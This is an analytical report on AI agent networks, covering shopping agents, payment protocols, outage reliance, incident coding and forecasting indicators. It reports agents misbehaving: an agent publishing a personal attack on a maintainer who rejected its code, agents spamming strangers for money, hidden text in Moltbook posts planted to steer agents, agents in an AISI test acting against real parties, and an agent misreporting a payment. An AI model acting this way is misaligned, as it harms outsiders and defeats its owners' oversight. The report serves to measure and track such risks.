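The number of accounts is a poor proxy for the number of purchases because setting up Muse is free, and Meta could promote it to people who already use its apps. *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (Rijo, 2026) describes one way to reach them. The average purchase value could also mislead, since a few flights and hotel bookings would raise it well above what a typical shopper spends.

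Zuckerberg also said that Stripe, which processes Muse's payments, had to raise credit limits in the first week because volumes exceeded expectations. He did not say by how much. These were probably limits on the total that Stripe would handle for Muse, not on what an owner lets the agent spend on its own. Raising them is some evidence of real purchases, because a processor takes on risk when it raises a limit. Stripe declined to comment to Osmonbekov, and Meta did not respond.

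OpenAI launched Dots in September and added a way to pay, ChatGPT Wallet, for some US subscribers on 13 November. It extended Dots to ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan worldwide on 2 December, but only US subscribers could approve purchases (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) cites 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, but these are potential customers, almost none of whom had the Wallet at launch. OpenAI had introduced an earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, in autumn 2025 and quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), so treating that launch as a sign of large-scale agent shopping would have been a false alarm.

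Neither company appears to have published a refund rate, which would help show how many purchases people wanted. Individual failures can be expensive. In The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, a reporter asked Muse to book a hotel. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary of the article, Muse reported that the payment had failed when the card had been charged, and it booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff cancelled one of the bookings.

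Some broader evidence also suggests that these agents are unreliable. Leading models failed over a third of everyday agent tasks on ShellBench, a test based on more than 10 million anonymised interactions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026), a Chinese news report. Not all of those tasks were purchases, so the figure cannot be used as a refund rate.

### How an agent gets permission to pay

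Both agents need the user's approval before they buy anything. In the UK, where Muse launched in November, each purchase needs a separate approval even if the owner has saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). A Dots user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a security check such as a fingerprint. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that the card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. Both products are therefore at the second stage of reliance, at least for purchases.

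OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard for purchases made through AI agents, in September 2025. Under ACP, the agent sends a basket to the shop's server, which replies with the total. Once the buyer confirms, the agent passes on a payment token that works only at that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The shop charges the token and remains the seller.

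Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from the same month, deals mainly with proving that the buyer authorized a purchase. Buyers sign the final basket if they are present. If they expect to be away, they can sign instructions in advance, such as to buy two concert tickets if they cost less than $150 each, and the agent may buy only within those terms. In a dispute, the shop and the card company can check what the buyer signed.

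This second kind of AP2 purchase belongs to the third stage because nobody approves the final basket. The share of AP2 purchases made on advance instructions would therefore directly measure how far people let agents spend on their own. Card companies and payment processors are well placed to publish that share, along with the dispute rate for each kind of purchase.

So far they have disclosed little. Visa announced in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases started by agents. That showed the technology worked, but the number is negligible for a card network. Shops may not have good numbers either, because they cannot count agents they don't recognise. Rijo reports that a merchant that blocks agents cannot tell a Muse customer from a bot.

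Meta's financial reports may eventually provide a better figure. The company plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. If it reported $50 million in fees at a rate of 2%, that would imply $2.5 billion in sales. Those fees would come from outside firms and pass through audited accounts, so they would be much harder to inflate than a count of agents.

### When one company runs the agents

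Meta runs all ten million Muse agents and can change or switch off any of them, so they do not make an open ecosystem by themselves. When Muse buys from an ordinary online shop, it uses a website built for people, much as the agent that negotiated for a car dealt with human salespeople.

This could change if agents start dealing with other companies' agents. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol that would let a customer's agent deal securely with a business's agent. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so an outsider's agent could write to them directly.

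Email is an open network because, although Google runs every Gmail account, nobody needs Google's permission to send email from another provider. Agents from Meta, OpenAI and thousands of shops would likewise form an open ecosystem if a newcomer's agent could join on published terms, but a set of private connections if each pair of companies had to sign a deal first. There are already signs of the second pattern. Le Recul's *Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Amazon banned Muse from its shop while Expedia joined it, and Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) notes that other retailers and service providers also ban agents.

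Concentration would matter even in an open system that anybody could join. If nine in ten customers' agents were Meta's Muse, one change by Meta could redirect most of the trade. Observers should therefore track both the share of purchases in which agents from different companies deal with each other and the largest company's share of those agents. The first share is probably close to zero today.

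### Limits, outages and contract terms

A rise in the amount agents may spend without approval is a good candidate for an early signal. Muse and Dots appear to allow no such spending now, so the first increase would be easy to spot, probably in a product announcement. But a company could announce a $1,000 limit that nobody uses, so a better measure is what agents spend without approval as a share of everything their owners buy. Faking that share would require real purchases from unrelated shops, but the data would have to come from the agent companies themselves.

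Losses during outages measure reliance more directly than surveys or usage data do, and they are harder to fake. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, the insurer Parametrix estimated that large US companies had lost $5.4 billion. A similar estimate for agents would need to account for work that was only postponed. If a firm that normally ships 100 orders a day ships 60 on the day its agents fail and 130 the next day, it has lost 10 orders out of 200, or 5%, although the first day alone suggests a loss of 40%.

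To show reliance on an open ecosystem, an outage also has to affect the open part of the system, as when shops lose sales because a public registry of agents or a shared payment service fails. Programmers who stop work when Claude fails depend on Anthropic. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours in February 2026, and apparently no outside business lost anything.

Researchers can study reliance without waiting for a failure by asking people to work without an agent. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to repeat a trial of this kind with software developers in early 2026. Some developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which spoiled the comparison but was itself a sign of reliance.

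Insurance terms could change before there are large losses, since insurers write policies for the coming year. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. However, an exclusion shows only that insurers are worried or uncertain. They could adopt it everywhere without receiving a single claim, so it would produce many false alarms. Premiums that firms pay specifically to cover their agents' mistakes are better evidence, because the firms must think the risk is worth insuring. It makes sense to measure these premiums as a share of everything those firms spend on liability insurance.

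Contracts between businesses are a signal more specific to open networks. A clause that settles who pays when one firm's agent misleads another's would suggest that both firms expect dealings between their agents to matter. But lawyers can easily copy a clause into many contracts, so how often firms negotiate it or claim under it is more informative than how often it appears. Most contracts are private, so this signal may become public only through disputes.

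### Whether reliance shows too late

At the fourth stage, this measure coincides with the outcome or comes after it, because a firm that suffers in an outage already depends on its agents. The third stage should come earlier, and some groups reach it long before others.

Programmers are the obvious group to watch for early signs of reliance. When Claude Code launched in February 2025, it asked people by default to approve its actions. About 18 months later, an automated check replaced those requests for most paid plans. OpenAI expects people to delegate more of their purchasing over time, according to Steele. If shopping agents took as long to make the same change, they might spend without approval by default around the middle of 2028. This is a rough guess from one case. Programmers can often undo a mistake more easily than a shopper can cancel a flight, which would slow the change, but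 competition between Meta and OpenAI could speed it up.

OpenAI's own staff are a more extreme case. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of their output across Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for organisational users elsewhere. Johnston and colleagues suggest that this is what use may look like once the obstacles to adoption are small, but they warn that OpenAI is unusual because its staff know the models very well and can use them without limit. Other firms may take years to reach that level, if they ever do.

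Dependence can also grow without any change in permissions. A bakery owner, for example, might approve every order an agent places and still forget how to place one. Asking a sample of firms each year to run a task without agents for a day would reveal this. Repeating the test with only outside agents switched off would show how much of the dependence is on agents reached through an open network.

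## Incidents in which agents acted across platforms

Usage data miss some of the best-documented effects of agents, which fell on people who had not chosen to use one, including a volunteer programmer and an ethics professor. In these cases an agent acted somewhere other than where its owner had started it, which is the simplest form of operational leverage. The case reports clearly show that single agents can do this, but they contain much less evidence that a network of agents made any difference.

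### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to the project on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews contributions, rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. According to Willison, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh.

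The post ran to 1,100 words and accused Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where somebody had linked directly to its post. This is only his impression, but it suggests the attack persuaded some readers. He spent hours that day writing a public reply. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and had to retract its article.

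Matplotlib's maintainers did not merge the agent's code. They later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they would have rejected it from a human too.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator said the agent had instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and set its own reminders to check for replies. By the same account, when the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, and after it was posted told the agent only that it "should act more professional". The agent kept running for another six days.

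The agent's personality file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!", but nothing about attacking people. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks. He put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it.

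The main evidence for the 75% is timing. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that it published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence about who chose the target, because the operator could have sent a message at any point. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* criticized much of the coverage as too credulous. The doubt about who chose the target mainly affects who deserves the blame, since the harm was the same either way.

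### Emails from the agents of iLands

iLands is an app in which people create agents that are supposed to earn their own living. The start-up PawLogic launched it in late July 2026. Thinking, writing and using tools all cost an agent tokens, and an agent that runs out goes dormant until it gets more. Within days, agents were emailing strangers. One wrote to the philosopher Toby Ord on 31 July about its dwindling balance.

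By September, emails from AI agents had become a nuisance. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, that he had received about 40 in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for a donation or paid work. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, got more than a dozen in three days, many offering to do his research for around $25. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), he complained that the bots were trying to take his job. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes another agent that asked the games site Rascal to advertise its five-page Dungeons & Dragons adventure.

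PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". Nobody outside the company has checked this. Even if it is true, PawLogic could have caused the emails without ordering them, because it built a system in which agents need income to keep running and gave them a way to email anyone.

According to figures from Tang that Smith (2026) reposted on 10 September, more than 27,000 agents were each spending an average of 230 tokens (about 23 cents) a day, and only 173 were dormant. Many agents were probably too new to have used up the 3,000 to 10,000 tokens they started with, which would last 13 to 43 days at the average rate. The app had been open for about 45 days, and Tang acknowledged that the company was covering a lot of the cost itself, so the low number of dormant agents doesn't show that the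 rest were supporting themselves. One agent emailed Koebler's newsroom to offer a story about agents selling while "almost nobody's buying".

A very small share of agents can send one person dozens of emails. The 40 emails Sebo received came from at most 40 agents, or 0.15% of the total.

PawLogic's press release *iLands launches* (2026) reports that agents cooperated inside the app, subcontracting work and forming a mutual-aid group that pooled tokens and recorded debts. This cooperation doesn't seem to have produced the emails. Tang told Sebo that the company was looking at "cross-agent deduplication", which implies that many agents had picked the same person without knowing about each other. They would probably have bothered him less if they had coordinated.

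PawLogic calls iLands an open ecosystem, but the company runs every agent on it. That made it fairly easy to add an unsubscribe link, which covers all of PawLogic's agents. Nobody could do the same for OpenClaw agents, because they run on thousands of private computers.

### Manipulation campaigns on Moltbook

Moltbook is open in this stricter sense, and the best-documented campaigns there look like the work of one person. *When Agents Talk*, from the security firm 10a Labs, found that two accounts with similar names published 7,179 hostile or manipulative posts on 31 January 2026, 4,999 of them in one minute. One set of posts called for an alliance of AI agents and "No more humans". The other contained hidden text meant to get agents to upvote and follow the accounts when they read it. The researchers concluded that a single operator had probably used a program to post all of it.

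The same study classified 18.28% of Moltbook's first 228,684 posts as harmful. Most of the 41,793 harmful posts were in a "manipulative" category that the researchers warn may be too broad. Only 3,378 posts, or 1.48% of all posts, were explicitly malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords. A security expert reviewed those by hand. The two accounts produced about 17% of the harmful posts, and without them the harmful share would be 15.6%.

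The instructions could have affected the owners of any agents that followed them, but the study did not measure whether any did. A stranger's post could have far less effect than an edit to Moltbook's own instruction files, because agents fetch those files in order to follow them.

### One agent's reach and a network's leverage

An agent has reach if it can affect something outside the place where it started. MJ Rathbun had reach, as did the agents of AI Village, a closed project run by the non-profit Sage. In December 2025, an AI Village agent sent the programmer Rob Pike an unwanted thank-you email, which Willison investigated. Koebler's *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (2026) aptly describes agents in general as now having enough power and permission to be "extremely annoying".

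A network has leverage only if the agents achieve something together that they would not have achieved separately:

total effect = sum of what each agent would have done alone + effect of their interaction

The 40 emails to Sebo seem to belong entirely to the first term. Doubling the number of agents might have doubled the emails, but the agents did not need each other to send them. Many independent actions can still add up to serious harm, as ordinary spam does. That would be a reason to limit how many emails agents can send, not a sign that an agent society was becoming powerful.

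In the matplotlib case, Moltbook probably contributed nothing to the attack, with one possible exception. The operator said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The agent could edit its own personality file, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had entered it. If the agent added that line because of something it read on Moltbook, the network contributed to the attack. Shambaugh had asked to see the file's history, and dated versions could help settle the question.

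The clearest interaction comes from a July 2026 safety test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills with internet access on and some safeguards off. One agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project, but the maintainer refused it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left online, though AISI found no resulting harm. Cheating spread in a similar way, through shared files, in Vaid's experiments. But the AISI agents all belonged to one organisation and had the same task. Nobody has documented a comparable case in which agents with unrelated owners substantially harmed an outsider.

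### How much an incident count can show

The well-documented MJ Rathbun case shows that an agent with an ordinary configuration can publish a personal attack. It doesn't show how common such attacks are, because nobody knows how many agents have had their code rejected without attacking anyone. It would be alarming if one rejection in 500 led to an attack, but much less so if the rate were one in 500,000.

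AISI ran the challenge 122 times, and agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, or 8%. The rate depended heavily on the model. Agents took such action in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and in 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 10 runs included 19 separate actions, most of them part of one agent's sustained effort, so the same events could be counted as 19 incidents, 10 or 1.

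Anthropic found a far lower rate when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. In three of them, or roughly 1 in 47,000, Claude had broken into real outside systems. AISI's rate is almost 4,000 times higher, but the difference is very weak evidence about which organisation's agents behave better, because AISI counted attempts as well as successes, used only a few models and gave them a very hard task. Neither rate applies to agents doing ordinary work with their safeguards on.

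Anthropic's count also depended on how thoroughly it searched. Its first search missed some transcripts, and when it found them in August, it discovered a fourth incident, dating from January. The count for any recent month will therefore tend to rise for some time, so a low early count is not reassuring.

For incidents among the public, the number of reports has three components:

reported incidents = agents in use × incidents per agent × share reported

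Incident reports can rise from 5 in one quarter to 30 in the next without any change in the danger per agent, if the number of agents doubles and the share of incidents reported triples. The iLands emails had begun by the end of July, but Smith, Koebler and Codega all wrote about them within two weeks in September. The number of emails probably did increase around then, since Sebo first noticed his on 9 September. Even so, a graph of news stories would show a sudden outbreak, although the emails had been going out for at least six weeks.

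Attention also brings in stories that may be false. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68* repeated a claim from Moltbook that an agent told to "save the environment" had locked its owner out of every account until the owner unplugged it. The newsletter called this an allegation and gave no evidence, and a reader asked whether it was a prank. Because the owner is unnamed and there is no record from any of the accounts, a careful count should leave the story out.

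An operator who wanted attention could also stage an incident by ordering an attack and then denying it. Profit is another possible motive, because somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the matplotlib story spreading widely, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. A count of incidents should therefore require a complaint from a real outsider who has their own records, since that is harder to fake.

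### What the AI Incident Database records

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms from AI. Its *Incident 1373* covers the matplotlib case and records the date, the systems involved, the alleged developers and deployers, and those allegedly harmed. The incident page has no visible field for whether another agent contributed.

The entry lists Moltbook and OpenClaw as alleged developers of the system. Moltbook's only known link is that the agent once spent time there, so a count of incidents by company would attribute this one to Moltbook on very weak evidence. The entry also names matplotlib's users among those harmed, although the agent's code never reached them.

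The number of reports attached to an entry is a poor measure of how well the incident has been confirmed. Of the six reports for this case, four are Shambaugh's own blog posts, one is Ars Technica's retraction notice, and one is an ordinary news story from The Register.

One event can also produce several entries. The AI Incident Database's page *Open-source maintainers* lists three incidents that harmed this group: the attack on Shambaugh, Ars Technica's invented quotations and the AISI test. The second happened only because of the first, and it involved a journalist using an AI tool, not an agent acting on its own. The database can also undercount, because it groups similar cases as "variants" of the first one reported. If another agent attacked another maintainer in the same way, the total might not change.

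A field for the role of other agents would be hard to fill in, though simple to add. AISI could trace what passed between its agents because it had the full record of every run, whereas Shambaugh could see only what the agent did publicly on GitHub. In an open ecosystem, each owner has only their own agent's logs. Investigators will therefore find agent-to-agent causes most easily in closed tests, where those causes matter least for judging whether open ecosystems are becoming consequential.

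### A coding scheme for incidents

Five fields would cover most of what an observer needs. The last column applies them to the matplotlib case:

| Field | What to record | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms crossed | Outside services on which the agent acted | GitHub, and a public website the agent published with GitHub's tools |
| Cost to others | Time, money, or damage to systems or reputation, and who estimated it | Hours of a volunteer's time and some harm to his reputation, by his own account |
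| Human instruction | The exact act, the kind of act, only a general goal, or unknown | Probably a general goal, with standing permission to blog and reply |
| Role of other agents | None known, parallel, contributing or necessary | None known, with a possible influence from Moltbook |
| Time to reversal | Time until the agent stopped, and until somebody undid the damage | Agent apologised within 51 hours and ran for six days; its post stayed up after the apology |

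The fourth field records how much other agents contributed to the outcome, as distinct from how widely the incident spread. "Parallel" means that several agents did the same thing independently, as the iLands agents apparently did. "Contributing" means that one agent used something another had produced, as in the AISI test. "Necessary" means that the outcome would not have happened without the other agents. This is the standard for calling a network consequential, and none of the cases here meets it.

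Time to reversal should be split into the time it takes to stop an agent and the time it takes to repair the harm, because stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. Shambaugh's reputation depends on what people remember and what search engines find, and no one can switch those off. The time to stop matters more for a network than for a single agent, because if copies of a harmful instruction have reached agents with a thousand owners, stopping the agent that wrote it achieves very little.

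Two people should code each case separately and compare their answers. They would probably agree on which platforms the agent used but disagree on whether a human instructed it, because the evidence is often only an anonymous operator's word. In those cases they could record odds, as Shambaugh did, instead of choosing yes or no.

The most useful number from the scheme would be the share of incidents in which other agents were contributing or necessary. Unlike the total, this share does not rise just because incidents get more publicity. If 2 of 40 recorded incidents involve other agents and reporting then triples for every kind of incident, the count becomes 6 of 120, which is still 5%. However, incidents involving a lone agent are currently much easier to notice, which would make the share too low. An agent that attacks somebody under its own name leaves a public trail, while a harmful instruction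 that passes through ten agents before reaching a victim may look like the fault of the last one. Investigators would therefore need to take a sample of serious cases, ask the owner for the agent's logs, and check where its instructions came from.

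## Forecasts, and a set of indicators with thresholds

People began making predictions about agent networks in Moltbook's first week, so some can already be scored. On 1 February 2026, Clark posed six questions in *Import AI 443*, each about what happens when a new development arrives. Clark expected all of these developments to happen "unusually quickly and at an unusual scale". Ten months later, Clark looks about right on the speed of most of them, but not on the scale.

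One question concerned a currency that agents could use to trade with each other. They have one in USDC, which Hodge found made up 99.6% of the money moving over x402. But much of that money goes to ordinary services, and the largest category of spending in the Chainalysis data reported by FintecDaily is the use of AI models. The lowest estimates of genuine spending are only about $5,000 to $22,000 a month.

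Clark also asked about people posting paid tasks for agents and agents posting them for people. Job boards of both kinds exist. ASPERN's live counter, *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, shows 413,569 jobs between agents on Base and about $1.0 million settled between agents in total. If both figures cover the same jobs, the average job paid about $2.40. The count does not show how many of these jobs began with a person. RentAHuman, where agents can hire people, had filled only about 2.4% of its advertised places in February.

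Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were good enough for some Moltbook agents from the start. On the day Clark wrote, a popular post described an agent switching from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Clark worried that no company could then cut such agents off.

The other two questions are harder to score. One is whether a lab will turn Moltbook's public posts into a training environment, which it could do without telling anyone. The other is whether agents will use the site as a shared notebook to influence newcomers and coordinate on a large scale. Vaid's experiments show that a shared file can change what agents do, but no one has documented large-scale coordination on an open network.

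Several of these developments had begun before Clark's essay could have reached many readers. Alexander, writing about the same weekend, already mentions a job board for agents, a market for human labour and a $1 payment in cryptocurrency. The list would have scored well on a yes-or-no basis within a week, when hardly any money was moving, so a useful forecast has to include a quantity.

### The strike planned for 1 March

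In Moltbook's first days, an agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed a strike in which agents would keep working for their owners but switch to open-source models for 24 hours, depriving the companies that sell access to closed models of a day's income. The agents provisionally chose 1 March 2026, and two others, DialecticalBot and DialecticClawd, offered to join. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that even a small strike would move him towards regarding Moltbook as real in an interesting sense.

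In *The Moltbook Phenomenon*, lambpetros writes that agents "staged a labor strike" before Meta bought the site, but gives neither a date nor a source. The strike is unconfirmed, and this is too little evidence to change anyone's view of Moltbook.

Post counts could mislead. Posts fell sharply after about 1 March, but Moltbook had just changed its checklist for agents, which may explain the drop. The strikers also planned to keep posting but change models, so a crawl of the site would probably miss a real strike. The agents' own logs would be better evidence because they would show which model each agent used before, on and after 1 March. They would also show what each owner had told its agent to do, which would help distinguish a strike the agents started from one an owner ordered.

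Alexander doubted that agents with a four-hour time horizon could organise something a month ahead. He estimated that this horizon doubles about every five months. A month of full-time human work is roughly 160 hours, or 40 times as long, so on that trend an agent could manage a month-long project alone by about spring 2028. But this strike needed much less than a month's work. A reminder for 1 March and a few messages might have been enough, so if it failed, the time horizon may not have been the reason.

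### Trillions by 2030

*Agentic Payments & Settlement*, a page from Nevermined, which sells payment software for agents, quotes two forecasts for 2030. McKinsey expects agentic commerce to generate $3 trillion to $5 trillion, and Gartner expects "machine customers" to control up to $30 trillion in annual purchases. The Gartner figure is about a quarter of today's world output. Much of the gap between the forecasts may come from different definitions, since a machine customer could include a printer that reorders its own ink.

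Measured x402 volumes are tiny by comparison. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) ties $32,900 of payments on Base to catalogued sellers over 30 days, as of 12 October, and cites a total of $1.2 million through facilitators. If that total also covers 30 days, the two figures equal about $400,000 and $15 million a year. To reach $3 trillion a year by the end of 2030, payments would have to double every two to three months.

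That comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasts, because agents can also shop with ordinary cards. A billion people whose agents each made 15 purchases of $200 a year would spend $3 trillion, which is not absurd if products like Muse spread. But two or three companies might run all those agents, so the forecasts could come true without any open ecosystem becoming consequential. Progress towards them is therefore a poor indicator of open ecosystems' importance.

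In *Machine Economy Rising*, a note from the investment research firm PitchBook, Yang (2026) estimates that $20 trillion of work is exposed to AI and that agents now carry out about 1% of it, or $200 billion. Yang also cites an estimate from the start-up Forsy that puts "agent GDP" at $36 billion a year. Forsy multiplies the size of each country's economy by a series of estimated shares, so errors in the shares multiply too. If three of them were each twice as high as they should be, the result would be eight times too high. Forsy's estimate also includes work in which an agent only helps a person who stays in charge.

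Neither number measures trade between agents. Yang's review of 40 agent products is more useful here. The products averaged 3.2 out of 5 for autonomy, and agents typically got stuck when information was not machine-readable, they lacked a login, or a payment needed a person.

### Fast models and slow institutions

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found most of them too slow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prizes was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

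Many of these misses may share one cause. Todd's early forecasts were too slow largely because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last. Forecasts that depend on the same wrong assumption amount to roughly one mistake, so the record does not prove that forecasters will keep underestimating AI. One especially aggressive forecast was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable targets had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

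Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that advanced AI is transformative, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. Two of them set out this position in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

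Todd's results partly support both views. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which fits the argument about institutions. But revenue and use at work also depend on organisations, and both grew faster than expected. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, although most forecasters had predicted 4%. Organisations can apparently move quickly when each can adopt a tool without waiting for the others.

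Trade between strangers' agents is harder, because both sides need contracts, refunds and legal recourse. The effects of edits to Moltbook's instruction files suggest that influence needs hardly any of this. Economic leverage will therefore probably grow at the slower pace that Kapoor and colleagues expect, while operational leverage could grow as fast as the models improve. This is a reason to allow several months before judging a payment trend but to investigate an incident immediately.

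### Nine proposed indicators

The nine indicators below cover money, action, reliance and persistence. The proposed thresholds are all based on judgement, because nobody knows their false-alarm rates yet.

| Kind | Indicator | Exact definition | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Independent receipts | USDC that x402 services in Coinbase's catalogue receive on Base each month from payers with no detected link to them | $1 million a month for three months |
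| Money | Loyal buyers | Groups of linked wallets, each counted once, that spend at least $100 a month in total and pay at least three unrelated sellers every month for three months | 1,000 buyers |
| Action | Outside adoption | Public software projects, unconnected to a tool's maker, that still use the tool 90 days after adopting it, where the tool first appeared on an agent forum | 50 projects, and twice as many as for similar tools released elsewhere |
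| Action | Off-site response | Share of agents that take a harmless action on another site within three days of an edit to their shared instructions, in a test their owners have agreed to | 10% of at least 1,000 agents, each with a different owner |
| Action | Joint incidents | Incidents that cost an outsider at least $10,000 and in which agents with unrelated owners were contributing or necessary | Three in 12 months |
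| Reliance | Unapproved spending | Share of the money spent through a consumer agent service for which no person approved the final purchase | 10% for two consecutive quarters |
| Reliance | Outage losses | Net loss to outside firms when a registry or payment service shared by many owners' agents fails, not counting orders that were only postponed | $10 million in one outage |
| Persistence | Buyers kept after a new fee | Share of a facilitator's buyers who still spend at least half as much six months after it starts charging | 50%, and within 10 percentage points of facilitators whose fees did not change |
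| Persistence | Paid ratings | Share of agents rated in a month that have ratings from at least five unrelated buyers, each with proof of payment | 25% |

The next table shows the available evidence for each indicator. The lead times are guesses, and the faking costs are for someone trying to reach the proposed threshold.

| Indicator | Public source | Latest reading | Cost to fake | Likely lead time |
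|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent receipts | Base's ledger and Coinbase's catalogue | About $20,000 a month up to June 2026, from Ling and colleagues | Mostly fees, if an operator hides the links between wallets | 6 to 18 months |
| Loyal buyers | Base's ledger | None published | At least $300,000, paid to unrelated sellers | 6 to 18 months |
| Outside adoption | GitHub and ClawHub | None published | High, because outside maintainers have to keep using the tool | 3 to 12 months |
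| Off-site response | None until somebody runs the test | None | Low, unless the testers verify the owners | Unknown, since it measures a capacity |
| Joint incidents | AI Incident Database, plus agents' logs | No documented case | Moderate, because it takes a cooperative victim with false records | Days to months |
| Unapproved spending | None until agent companies or card networks report it | Apparently zero for Muse and Dots | Low for a company that misreports, high for anyone else | One to two years |
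| Outage losses | Insurers' estimates | No known case | High | None, because it confirms dependence |
| Buyers kept after a new fee | Base's ledger | Not yet calculated for Coinbase's January 2026 fee | The new fees, plus money the operator can reuse | 6 to 12 months |
| Paid ratings | ERC-8004 records | No matching figure, but 669 ratings on Base cited an x402 payment in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* | Five small purchases per agent | One to three years |

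The reading for independent receipts is older than x402intel's $32,900 but fits the definition better. x402intel counts any payment that reached a catalogued seller, so its figure may include payments from payers linked to that seller. Paid ratings are still far from their threshold. ASPERN found that 89% of rated agents had exactly one rater, and that ten addresses had written 38% of all ratings.

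The set excludes three popular numbers: agent registrations, token growth and working agent hosts. ASPERN counts 1.68 million ERC-8004 registrations, but only 12% have a readable description. Tokens, the units of text that models process, measure input, although Yang treats their growth as a sign of a machine economy. Google's monthly total rose from 9.7 trillion in May 2024 to 3.2 quadrillion two years later, but an agent that uses ten times as many tokens to book the same hotel room has produced nothing extra. The number of working agent hosts depends too much on how they are checked. ASPERN's page reports that 270 of 2,040 hosts answered, but also gives a median response time for 575 hosts that answer.

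### Three thresholds in more detail

Loyal buyers are the best indicator of economic leverage in this set, because people who keep buying from several unrelated sellers probably find agent commerce useful. A thousand of them would spend at least $100,000 a month, about five times the latest figure for all independent receipts. They would equal roughly 18% of the 5,620 buyers that x402intel counted on Base in 30 days.

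The current number is probably far below 1,000. About half of the addresses in ASPERN's data paid only once, while 446 addresses made 87% of all payments. Ling and colleagues report that 95% of payers on Solana sent at least 90% of their payments to one recipient. x402intel's *What does on-chain demand quality look like across x402 sellers?* (2026) classed 548 of 1,487 sellers as having demand spread across buyers, but a seller can have many buyers who never buy from any other seller.

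A threshold of 100 loyal buyers would give an earlier warning, but a group of hobbyists could reach it, and faking it would cost only $30,000 over three months. A threshold of 10,000 would be more reliable but might leave little time to act. Even at 1,000, someone promoting a token might be willing to spend $300,000 to fake the signal, so this indicator needs support from another kind of evidence.

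The threshold for joint incidents is deliberately low, at three in a year. One case could be a fluke or a stunt, but waiting for 20 would mean accepting a lot of harm first. A false alarm would take little work to handle, since the immediate response would be to ask owners for their agents' logs. The $10,000 minimum excludes ordinary spam and would have excluded the attack on Shambaugh. The indicator counts incidents instead of measuring a rate per agent because the total harm to outsiders affects how consequential the ecosystem is, even if each agent is becoming safer.

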